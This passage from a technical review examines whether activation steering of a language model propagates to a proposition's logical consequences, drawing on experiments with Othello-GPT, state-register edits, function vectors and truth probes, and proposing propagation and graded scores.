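*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) connects this difficulty to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots doesn't settle whether both are American, both are Canadian or both are from somewhere else. Denials are especially likely to leave such questions open. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister could live in many other places. Similarly, making a model reject "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" leaves the river question open, whereas making it accept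 "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" answers it.

Even a fully rational agent's conclusions depend on what else it believes. Hase and colleagues point out that a surprising answer may come from a faulty update or from an unchecked background belief. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes with no source, evidence or conversation to help interpret it. Many implications only make another claim more or less likely. For example, learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of the chance that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

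Confirming the background facts in step 2 removes some of these problems, and the in-context runs can help with others. If a model's answers vary between runs even with the proposition in its prompt, the query probably has no settled answer for that model, and the researcher should drop it.

### Where and when the vector acts

For every token it processes, a model stores vectors in the key-value cache, which attention at later tokens can read. A steering vector added at an early token changes what the model stores for that token in later layers, and the change remains after the researcher stops adding the vector.

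A prompt might give the premise "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and then ask whether the tower is in Italy. If the researcher adds a truth vector at every token, it also acts on the token from which the model predicts its answer. Part of the vector then passes through the residual stream to the output, where it may raise the probability of "Yes" whatever the question. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a clear example of a vector acting directly on the output in mathematical reasoning. Adding a vector at the last layer made models more accurate, but much of the gain also appeared without the vector when the researchers added to each prompt the single token whose probability the vector had changed most.

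If the vector is applied only to the premise's tokens, the change can reach the answer only through later computation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) uses this design. It shifts LLaMA-2-13B's activations in layers 8 to 14, at the word that marks the premise as correct or incorrect and at the period after it, and then measures the probability of the hypothesis.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, separated the steering from the answer even more cleanly. They added a vector for a concept, such as bread or death, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The model couldn't detect the steering from its own odd output, because they had written the first turn in advance. When the prompt also included a document on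 how a model might notice such a change, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The experiment tested whether the model noticed steering, not whether it held a belief, but it shows that changing the cache from an earlier turn is enough to alter a later answer.

Steering only the premise still doesn't prove that the model inferred anything, because attention might produce "Italy" just by copying a general association with Rome from the premise to the answer. The test therefore still needs the negations and unchanged facts. If a task has known rules, a researcher can also keep the steered state fixed and change the next operation.

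Steering the last token of the prompt counts as steering the prompt, but the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token, so the vector can directly influence a one-word answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering only this token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer. It could even change the format of a final answer that came after reasoning. The vector's effect may have persisted through the cache, or the vector may have changed the first few words, which the model then read as it continued. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by fixing the opening words of the answer, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did.

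Placement also changes how strong the vector must be. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the maximum strength for a LLaMA model was 3 when the vector acted on all tokens, 5 on all prompt tokens and 80 on the last prompt token alone. Comparing placements at the same strength would therefore be unfair. It makes more sense to adjust the strength for each placement until the answer to the direct question changes by the same amount, and then compare the answers about the belief's consequences.

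A vector may fail only because of where it is added. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) steered the tense and aspect of verbs and found that one vector could succeed, do nothing or ruin the text on the same example, depending on where it was added. Steering during generation worked more consistently than steering the prompt. But *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained vectors specifically to act on a few prompt tokens, and these were better at introducing a concept into the model's answers than vectors that acted on the whole text. If premise-only steering fails even on the direct question, the next step is to try a vector trained for that placement.

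### Balancing yes and no

Models' answers to yes/no questions can be biased in ways unrelated to the content. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models classification tasks on legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as yes/no questions. In English, the yes/no format raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. When asked whether they *disagreed*, four of the five models also gave more answers equivalent to "no", even though "no" then meant the opposite.

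A steering vector can bias the model toward "Yes" or "No" regardless of the question. Each consequence should therefore have one query whose right answer changes from "No" to "Yes" and another whose right answer changes from "Yes" to "No", such as the questions about Italy and France. A vector that only made "Yes" more likely could produce the right answer about Italy but not about France, so it would get at most half of the queries right.

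Unrelated control questions can also reveal a bias, but they should include some the model is unsure about, because easy ones may miss it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, such as whether water contains hydrogen and oxygen. On questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the shift reached 25.8 points. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 20 unrelated questions, each asked 750 times under steering. For a Llama model, "yes" answers rose clearly only on the question about snakes, to 11.2%.

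Strong steering can also produce answers that are neither yes nor no, as happened with Claude Opus 4.1 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). If the researcher discards those answers, a vector that makes most answers unusable could still appear to work well, judging by the rest.

### The propagation rate

The simplest score is a proportion:

propagation rate = (eligible queries answered as the proposition requires) ÷ (all eligible queries)

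A query is eligible if steering achieved direct success for its proposition and the model knows the background facts. Suppose a researcher steers 100 propositions with five consequence queries each and achieves direct success for 80, which leaves 400 queries. If the model knows the background facts for 300 of these and gives the required answer to 90 of the 300, the propagation rate is 30%. If the same model gives the required answer to 240 of the 300 with the propositions in its prompt and to 6 without any intervention, the in-context ceiling is 80% and the baseline is 2%. Steering therefore achieved well under half of what the model could do with the same information in its prompt.

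The propagation rate leaves out propositions on which steering failed, so it should be reported with the direct success rate. A method that worked on only the ten easiest propositions might have a higher propagation rate than one that worked on 80. Facts that should stay unchanged should be scored separately, since including them would reward a vector that did nothing.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about events after the training data ends, the original model declined about half the time and the model trained on synthetic documents about 20% of the time. They scored only the answers given. For a propagation rate, keeping refusals in the denominator and reporting their number is safer, because otherwise the steered and unsteered scores may cover different questions.

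### A graded score

A proportion of right answers misses smaller changes. If steering raises the probability of "Italy" from 5% to 45%, the model may still answer "France" every time. To measure such changes, let q be the steered proposition and h a consequence. The law of total probability states that

P(h) = P(h|q) × P(q) + P(h|not q) × [1 − P(q)],

where P(h|q) is the probability of h if q is true. Suppose that steering changes P(q) but leaves the two conditional probabilities as they were. Subtracting the equation before steering from the equation after it gives

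expected change in P(h) = [P(h|q) − P(h|not q)] × change in P(q).

For example, suppose steering raises P(q) from 0.02 to 0.80, and that P(h | q) is 0.95 and P(h | not q) is 0.05. The expected change in P(h) is (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.78, or about 0.70, which would take P(h) from about 0.07 to 0.77. If P(h) actually rises by 0.25, the graded score is 0.25 ÷ 0.70, or about 36%. The score is unreliable when the two conditional probabilities are close, because the expected change is then near zero.

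The assumption behind the formula resembles an account of steering by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They propose that steering changes a model's prior, its confidence in something before it considers the evidence in the prompt, whereas examples in the prompt act as evidence. In their main tests, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, half of which a given persona, such as a psychopath, would endorse and half of which it would reject. They varied the steering strength m and the number N of examples in the prompt, and fitted the equation

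log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γN^k,

where a, b, γ and k are constants estimated from the data and k is below 1. Log-odds are the logarithm of P/(1 − P). The equation predicted the model's average probabilities at strengths left out of the fitting very well, with a correlation of 0.98. Steering at a given strength therefore moved the log-odds by about the same amount however many examples the prompt contained. This held only within a limited range of strengths, and one other model, phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering.

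The same shift in log-odds can change probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. The shift that raises P(q) from 0.02 to 0.80 would raise another proposition's probability from 0.50 to 0.995, an increase of only 0.495. Raw changes in P(h) therefore aren't comparable across propositions, and dividing by the expected change corrects for this.

The graded score can also help detect a direct push on the consequence h. If the vector shifted the log-odds of h by as much as those of q, P(h) in the example would rise from 0.07 to about 0.93, which gives a graded score of 123%. A score well above 100% therefore suggests that the vector acts on h directly or that the conditional probabilities have changed. A moderate score doesn't rule out a direct push, because a weaker one could produce any score below 100%.

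Bigelow and colleagues treated the probability of the persona's answer as the model's belief in the persona. They didn't measure a separate conclusion that should follow from that belief, or test whether the conditional probabilities stay fixed under steering. Steering may change these probabilities. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model's reading of a story towards sadness also changed how much it read the story as being about anger. A vector for Rome could likewise change what the model associates with Italy, and therefore change P(h|q). Researchers can check this by measuring the conditional probabilities again under steering.

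To get any of these probabilities, a researcher can ask the model for a number. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 prompts about each of many uncertain cases, asking for probabilities, decisions and bets. A single inferred degree of belief predicted the answers of the most capable models well, and the probabilities they stated were relatively good measures of it. Weaker models were much less predictable, which is a problem because much steering research uses small models. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead estimated conditional probabilities by applying a probe to the model's activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P". Across 12 models, the estimates were seldom exactly coherent, but small adjustments usually made them so.

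Unsteered models don't fully obey the law of total probability either. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for P(X), the probabilities of an unstated cause and the probabilities of X given that cause, each in a separate conversation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one calculated from the other probabilities by less than two percentage points on average. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap averaged 0.37 in log-odds and reached 0.80 on claims that depended on a bridge entity and came with only verbal descriptions of the evidence. Near a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.80 is about 19 percentage points. A graded score of 80% could reflect the model's ordinary inconsistency, so researchers need to measure that inconsistency before steering.

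Hase and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate the correct conditional probabilities instead of relying on a model's own. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on sentences about people and places, in which some facts affected the probability of others. For example, a person's education made some occupations more likely. A separate statistical model of the same sentences used the law of total probability to calculate the correct probability of each occupation, summing over the possible places of education. They then edited the language model's weights to change facts such as where someone had studied. The edited model gave the new fact every time, but when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, it gave that new answer only 1% of the time.

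## Does a model compute from a steered state when the rules are known?

Questions about the Eiffel Tower are an awkward test because the right answers depend on many other things the model knows. In a board game or a small puzzle, the rules alone determine what follows from a change, so a researcher can calculate the correct answer to every consequence query. Most of the evidence from such tasks is about state edits, which replace one value the model is tracking.

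### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To predict legal moves, it helps to know the colour of every disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of the squares played, so the model never saw a board. Even so, its most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A probe could recover the board from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer.

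To find out whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations at the latest move until the probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, leaving the list of moves unchanged. If the altered board had, say, nine legal moves, they took the model's nine most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model scored against the same altered boards. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Because this score covers every legal move, it also penalizes an edit that disturbs predictions it should have left unchanged.

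The original probe was a small neural network, and a linear one worked poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. This made ordinary steering possible. Adding a direction to flip a disc's colour left 0.10 errors on average, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without steering. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and concluded that they all learned the board's layout.

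Editing one layer is usually not enough. Li and colleagues edited every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers can still draw on information about the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's old colour, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues added their vectors at every layer. An edit that continues to the last layer could also act directly on the output, so these results are weaker evidence about computation than they first appear. But the direction for a given square and colour is the same in every game, while the moves that become legal depend on all the other discs, so a fixed push towards certain moves would produce many errors.

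A model may also have more than one way to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a simpler method when few squares are empty, since most of those are then legal. Editing the board representation still worked in these positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. But a similar shortcut could let a language model answer a consequence query without using the steered proposition.

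A vector can also change the moves by changing the rules instead of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on pairs of games, including standard Othello paired with a variant in which a move flips only the outermost trapped discs. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Adding a vector for the variant at layer 5 made the model give more probability to moves that fit the variant, but a probe for the variant's board became hardly more accurate. The researchers also traced how the model identifies which game it is playing and steered the components involved. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, standard Othello's share of the probability went from 0.48 to 0.68 with steering towards standard Othello and to 0.01 with steering towards the variant. Steering a comparable attention head had no effect. Someone who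 saw only the moves could easily have mistaken the change in them for a successful edit of the board.

### A puzzle with a hidden part

Shih and colleagues used a larger language model and a much smaller world, with eight states. Each state consists of a region (C, F, J or M) and a phase (P or R). The model reads a starting state and a list of moves, and has to work out where they lead.

The region is easy to track because the order of the moves doesn't affect it. The phase does depend on the order: move Q followed by move T leads to the same region as T followed by Q, but to the opposite phase. The researchers used two sets of rules, called Q8 and D8 after the mathematical groups they come from. In D8, making move T twice restores both the region and the phase. In Q8, it restores the region but flips the phase. In both cases the next state is

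s_next = m · s,

where s is the current state, m is the next move and the dot stands for the rule that combines them.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write down the state after every move. For the main test, they supplied a correct written record up to the current state and edited the activation at the token that gives its phase, at layer 12 of 28:

z̃ = z + Π_U(μ(s̃) − μ(s)).

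Here z is the original activation, s̃ is the state with the same region and the opposite phase, and μ(s) is the average activation for state s. Π_U keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen 16-dimensional subspace of the 3,584-dimensional activation space. The edit is therefore called a rank-16 edit, and the part of the activation it changes is called a register. The text doesn't change, so it might still read "M R" while the edited activation stands for "M P".

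If the model computes from the edited value, the next phase it writes should be the one that m · s̃ gives. The register edit produced that phase in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions perpendicular to the register, produced it in about 2%. In a second model, Mistral-7B, the register edit produced it in 93% and 94% of cases.

Training the model to write out the states was essential. In the original Qwen model and a copy fine-tuned on the same moves but only the final states, the edit left the next phase at chance. A probe could read the current phase perfectly at the edited token in all three versions, because the token is the letter for that phase. The versions differed in whether they used that information to compute the next state.

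A useful comparison is to change the written state instead of the activation. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model to solve multiplication and grid problems with written working, then replaced one intermediate number with a random one. The later steps usually changed to match. For example, when they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model gave 59471 for 8493 × 7 instead of 59451. The most common failures in multiplication came from shortcuts. When multiplying by 1, the model often copied the other number and ignored the altered digit. So even a written value may have no effect if the model has an easier way to continue.

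### Supplying a state or supplying an answer

The edit could produce high agreement just by making one phase letter more likely. To test this, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move to one that should lead to the opposite phase. If the edit only made P or R more likely, the model would give the same letter after either move. Instead, its answer changed with the move. Answers fitted the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

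They ran another test to see whether the edit brings a ready-made continuation with it. They took the replacement from a different sequence in which the counterfactual state really occurred, and in which the next phase conflicted with the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and followed the imported continuation in the rest. For Mistral-7B, the gaps in these two tests ranged from 84 to 89 points.

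A steered fact should pass the same kind of test. If a vector makes the model answer "Italy" both when asked for the Eiffel Tower's country and when asked for the river in its city, the vector has only promoted that answer and hasn't changed where the model locates the tower.

An edit could pass both tests just by reversing the letter the model was about to write, because flipping the current phase always flips the next phase, whatever the move. Results from blocking attention links make this less likely. In Q8, blocking the link from the current phase to the prediction of the next state at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect, while blocking the matching link from the region left it almost unchanged. In D8, the effect was spread over more links, and blocking four together removed about 69% of it. A task with more possible states would be a stricter test, such as the one in *(How) Do Language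 Models Track State?* (2025), where models track the positions of several objects through a series of rearrangements. An edited arrangement there would have many possible wrong successors, so reversing a letter would not be enough to find the right one.

Shih and colleagues also let the Qwen model write the whole record itself. They kept only cases in which it had made no mistake before the edit, which was 46% of cases in Q8 and 77% in D8. The next phase followed the edited state in 66% of the kept cases in Q8, just below the 70% threshold they had set for success, and in 90% in D8. The final answer followed it in 72% in Q8 and 85% in D8. In D8, each of the next three states fitted the edit about 86% of the time.

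This persistence is weaker evidence of a lasting internal change than it may seem, because after the first step the model can read the new state from its own text. The step immediately after the edit matters most, because the visible text still gives the old phase.

### The same answer from a different vector

Researchers usually make steering vectors by averaging activations over prompts, without first locating a register. Function vectors are one example. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and identified a small set of attention heads that helped the model work out what the task was. For each task t, they averaged the output of each head over many prompts and added the averages:

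v_t = Σ ā_t, summed over the selected heads.

They then added this vector to prompts without examples, which raised GPT-J's accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. They interpret a function vector as a trigger for a procedure the model already has.

A function vector represents a task rather than a proposition. As with a steered belief, though, we can ask whether a vector that works has put the model into the state the model would normally have reached by itself.

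Shih and colleagues first built function vectors for flipping the phase in Q8. These vectors produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. But the change they made to the activation was 2.2 times as large as the register edit and pointed in a rather different direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.254 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the change's squared length lay in the register's subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vectors did not write directly to the register.

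The overlap may matter more than those percentages suggest. The function vector is 2.2 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine of 0.254 with it, so its component along the edit is a little over half the edit's length. Shih and colleagues also found that a single direction is enough to flip the phase in Q8. Much of the function vector's success could therefore come from the small part it shares with the register. Removing that part and repeating the test would show whether it does.

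### How large is a natural change?

The same researchers then tested ordinary word tasks, asking Qwen2.5-7B to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B to translate English words into Spanish. For each query, they wrote two prompts with the same ten examples. One paired every input with its correct output, and the other shuffled the outputs, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". The difference between the activations at the end of the two prompts shows how much the model's state naturally changes when the examples make sense.

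They started from the shuffled prompt and measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the final token's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer with those from the correct prompt. This made both models prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives each intervention's effect as a fraction of the gain from this replacement.

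| Change to the final token of the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, from the chosen layer onwards | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
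| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At the strength where it worked, the function vector was 77 times as large as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When scaled to the natural size, it had almost no effect. The large vector does not reproduce the activation that the correct prompt produces at that layer.

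The failure of the one-layer replacement is harder to interpret because the earlier tokens still contain the shuffled examples, and later layers can read them again, much as later layers in Othello-GPT could recover the original board. The model may therefore have a natural state for the task that is spread over several tokens or layers, which Shih and colleagues say their test cannot rule out.

When vectors of equal size were compared in Llama, only the function vector for translation had a clear positive effect. In the same comparison in Qwen, a function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the one for the past tense, and both worked better than a random vector. A researcher who had compared the past-tense vector only with the random one could have misread its success as specific to the past tense. A random vector is therefore too weak a control for a steered belief. A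 vector of the same size built from an unrelated proposition would better show whether the effect depends on the steering vector's intended meaning.

An unnatural activation can still be useful. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under realistic assumptions that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce, even when the steering vector is small. Prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one almost never lands exactly on another. Yet Othello-GPT predicted the right moves even for boards that no game could reach. What the model computes from an activation is therefore better evidence than whether the activation could have arisen naturally, although a vector 77 times the natural size gives more reason to suspect side effects.

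### Does the vector carry the meaning of an answer?

In one of two further experiments on what function vectors do after the layer where they enter, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a task state of its own, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all seven vectors tested in each model, subtraction removed the task-specific effect until it was applied late in the network, around layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The behaviour therefore depended on the added vector itself through most of the computation.

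In the other experiment, they kept the task the same but changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. If the vector meant "give the correct answer", its effect should have moved to the other label when the assignment changed. Instead, the part of the effect that followed the assignment was slightly negative in both models, and another part stayed with the same label whichever answer it stood for.

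This experiment would be easy to adapt to a steered proposition. A researcher could ask the model to answer A if the Eiffel Tower is in Italy and B if it is not, then swap the letters. If the steering has changed where the model places the tower, the answer should change from A to B. If it has only made one letter more likely, the answer will stay the same.

### From puzzles to ordinary questions

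The register results show that an internal edit can give a language model a value that it then uses in its computation. But researchers had trained these models to write out each state, in a task with eight states and exact rules. Results without that training were at chance, so it is unclear how often an ordinary model stores a fact in a form that an edit can replace so cleanly. The comparisons with natural activations cover only one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The difference between Qwen and Llama could therefore equally be a difference between the past-tense and Spanish tasks.

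For most beliefs, no one can write down an update rule like s_next = m · s. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo et al., 2026) proposes a test that needs no such rule. The researchers record a model's state after it has read a text, and only then choose whether to ask for a comparison, an inversion, a check or a further step. Two states count as equivalent if the model responds to all these requests in the same way from either one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, a single compact code for all requests described the responses more economically than a separate code for each. The method is not yet fully reliable. On 16 small networks whose structure the researchers knew, it identified 14 correctly, but it found a shared code in one of the 12 networks that had none, which is above the 5% error rate they had set as acceptable.

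The same approach could extend the changed-move test to steered facts. A researcher would steer the proposition before choosing the questions, so that no vector could be tuned to a particular answer. Two-step questions are a closer natural-language equivalent, since swapping the bridge entity inside the model should change the final answer in a way that depends on the second step.

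## Does steering a premise change what it entails or contradicts?

Someone who accepts the premise that December falls in New York's winter should also accept the hypothesis it entails, that the city's shortest days come in December. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem, Markov and Vossen, 2024, revised 2025) used sentences of this kind to test whether moving a model's representation of a premise towards "false" also moves its representation of the hypothesis. The representation of the hypothesis moved by up to about ten percentage points on their scale. But the researchers measured this in the model's activations, not its answers, and inference is only one possible explanation.

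### Four ways to find a truth direction

The researchers wrote each statement in two versions, one calling it correct and the other calling it incorrect, so that exactly one version is true. They recorded the activation at the period that ends each version, x⁺ for the affirmed one and x⁻ for the denied one. After subtracting the overall average, a probe turns an activation into a probability of being true:

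p(x) = σ(θ · x),

where θ is the truth direction and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The methods differ in how they choose θ. The difference of means is the subtraction of averages that Marks and Tegmark used for steering. Logistic regression looks for the θ that best predicts which version of each statement is true. It minimizes the average of

−[y ln σ(θ · d) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(θ · d))],

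where d is the difference between the two versions' activations, and y is 1 if the affirmed version is true and 0 if it is false. Confident mistakes add most to this sum.

Both methods need to know which statements are true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) does not. It minimizes the average of

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from satisfying the first by giving both a probability of 0.5. On this data CCS often failed to settle on a good direction, so Schouten and colleagues devised a variant, contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), which minimizes the average of

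‖x⁺ − Px⁻‖², with P = I − 2θθᵀ and θ of length 1.

Multiplying by P reflects an activation across the plane perpendicular to θ, so CCR looks for the direction θ along which a statement and its denial are mirror images.

### Science questions and unseen pictures

The first dataset, EntailmentBank, contains school science questions with the facts that support each answer. In one prompt, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Two premises follow, each labeled correct or incorrect: that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during its winter. The hypothesis is that a given answer is correct. The premises entail this hypothesis if the given answer is December and contradict it if the answer is June.

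The second, SNLI, pairs descriptions of pictures. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" entails "The children are wet". The model isn't given the picture, so without the premise it should have no information about whether the hypothesis is true. However, the wording of an SNLI hypothesis often predicts its label, and a probe can learn that pattern instead of truth.

Labeling a description "correct" or "incorrect" avoids a problem with negating it using "not". "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children, whereas calling "Four children are playing in some water" incorrect leaves open how many there are.

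### Do irrelevant premises change the reading?

Before steering anything, Schouten and colleagues measured how the text of a premise affects the probe's output for the hypothesis, h. They call the change produced by an affirmed premise, q⁺, the premise effect:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

The average size of this change is the probe's premise sensitivity. Four error scores express other changes as multiples of PE:

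- E1 is the size of the change when random letters replace the letters of the premise.
- E2 is the size of the change when the premise is a real sentence that does not bear on the hypothesis.
- E3 = max{[p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, 0}. It is positive when denying the premise pushes the hypothesis in the same direction as affirming it.
- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|. It is positive when it matters whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise.

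A perfect model would score 0 on E1 and E2. E3 and E4 correspond to two reasonable ways of reading a prompt. A model should score 0 on E3 if it treats the labels as correct, and 0 on E4 if it ignores them and evaluates each premise itself. For any one example, the E3 and E4 scores add up to at least 1.

These are the results for Llama-2-13B on EntailmentBank, with each probe at its most accurate layer:

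| How the hypothesis was read | Entailed, premise "correct" | Entailed, premise "incorrect" | Contradicted, premise "correct" | Contradicted, premise "incorrect" | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| CCR | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 1.48 | 1.20 |
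| The model's own choice of "correct" or "incorrect" | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 1.38 | 1.18 |

The probes clearly respond to relevant premises, including the one trained on hypotheses alone, but they also respond to nonsense. A string of random letters changed the hypothesis-only probe's reading about one and a half times as much as the real premise did. Training with premises in the prompt reduced this ratio to 0.70, which is still large.

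E2 may overstate the problem on EntailmentBank, because its irrelevant premises are distractors that someone had ranked as possibly useful. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one distractor is "Clouds / dusts block visible light", which, unlike random letters, a model could reasonably take into account.

Denials worked better on EntailmentBank, where E3 was 0.07 with the difference of means, than on SNLI, where it was 0.40. When the prompt called a picture's description incorrect, the probe's output still tended to shift as if the description were partly true. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to them.

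### Moving the premise towards false

For the steering experiment, they used Llama-2-13B, EntailmentBank and directions learned with premises in the prompt. The premises were labeled "correct". In layers 8 to 14, the researchers subtracted the truth direction from the activations at the word "correct" and at the period after it. Every shift was as long as the distance between the average true and average false activation, whichever method had supplied the direction. They then read the hypothesis, whose own tokens they had not steered, and computed

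p(h; do(q⁺ − θ)) − p(h; q⁺),

where "do" marks an intervention on the activations.

Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Directions from the difference of means and from CCR had more effect than the direction from logistic regression, even though logistic regression had given the most accurate probe.

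In the table above, changing each premise's label in the text from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the difference-of-means reading for entailed hypotheses by 28 points and raised it for contradicted ones by 25, which suggests how large the steering effect could have been. Steering changed the readings by at most a little over a third as much. This comparison is rough because the largest steering effect may come from a different layer.

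Schouten and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, moving premises labeled "incorrect" towards true. They present the results only as a graph in an appendix, with no numbers or discussion in the text. The graph's scale runs ten points in each direction, which suggests the effects were no larger than in the main experiment.

### Inference, copying or damage?

Steering the premise lowered the reading for entailed hypotheses and raised it for contradicted ones, which is the best evidence that the model took the relation between the sentences into account. Attention could have copied the added vector from the premise to the hypothesis without any inference, and the copy would have shown up in the measurement because the researchers read the hypothesis along the same direction they used to steer the premise. But copying would have lowered the reading for both kinds of hypothesis.

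They also count against a simpler explanation of how models link true statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) develops the idea that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false. Llama-3-8B's predictions about which language a person speaks changed when false sentences came first. A general signal that the text is unreliable might help explain why even irrelevant premises change the probes' outputs, but it would not make a contradicted hypothesis more credible.

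Damage is harder to rule out. With a premise labeled "correct", entailed hypotheses start near 0.86 and contradicted ones near 0.17. If the intervention scrambled the premise and weakened its influence, both would move towards the middle, as Schouten and colleagues found. An equally long shift along the logistic-regression direction had a weaker effect, which is some evidence against damage. A shift in a random direction would be a better control, but they report none. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which tested perpendicular directions, found larger models especially robust to them, so the risk of damage may be greater in small models.

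The reverse experiment, whose result appears only as a graph in the appendix, is the more informative of the two because it could separate these explanations. Moving a denied premise towards true should raise the scores of entailed hypotheses from about 0.58 towards 0.86, away from the middle, which damage alone would not do.

The choice of tokens also limits the conclusion. The researchers steered the premise's label and the period after it, so the vector may have had much the same effect as replacing "correct" with "incorrect". That would still change how the model treats the premise, but it doesn't show that the model would deny the premise if asked. The researchers didn't test this, so there is no direct success rate against which to measure propagation.

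### Why negation is a difficult case

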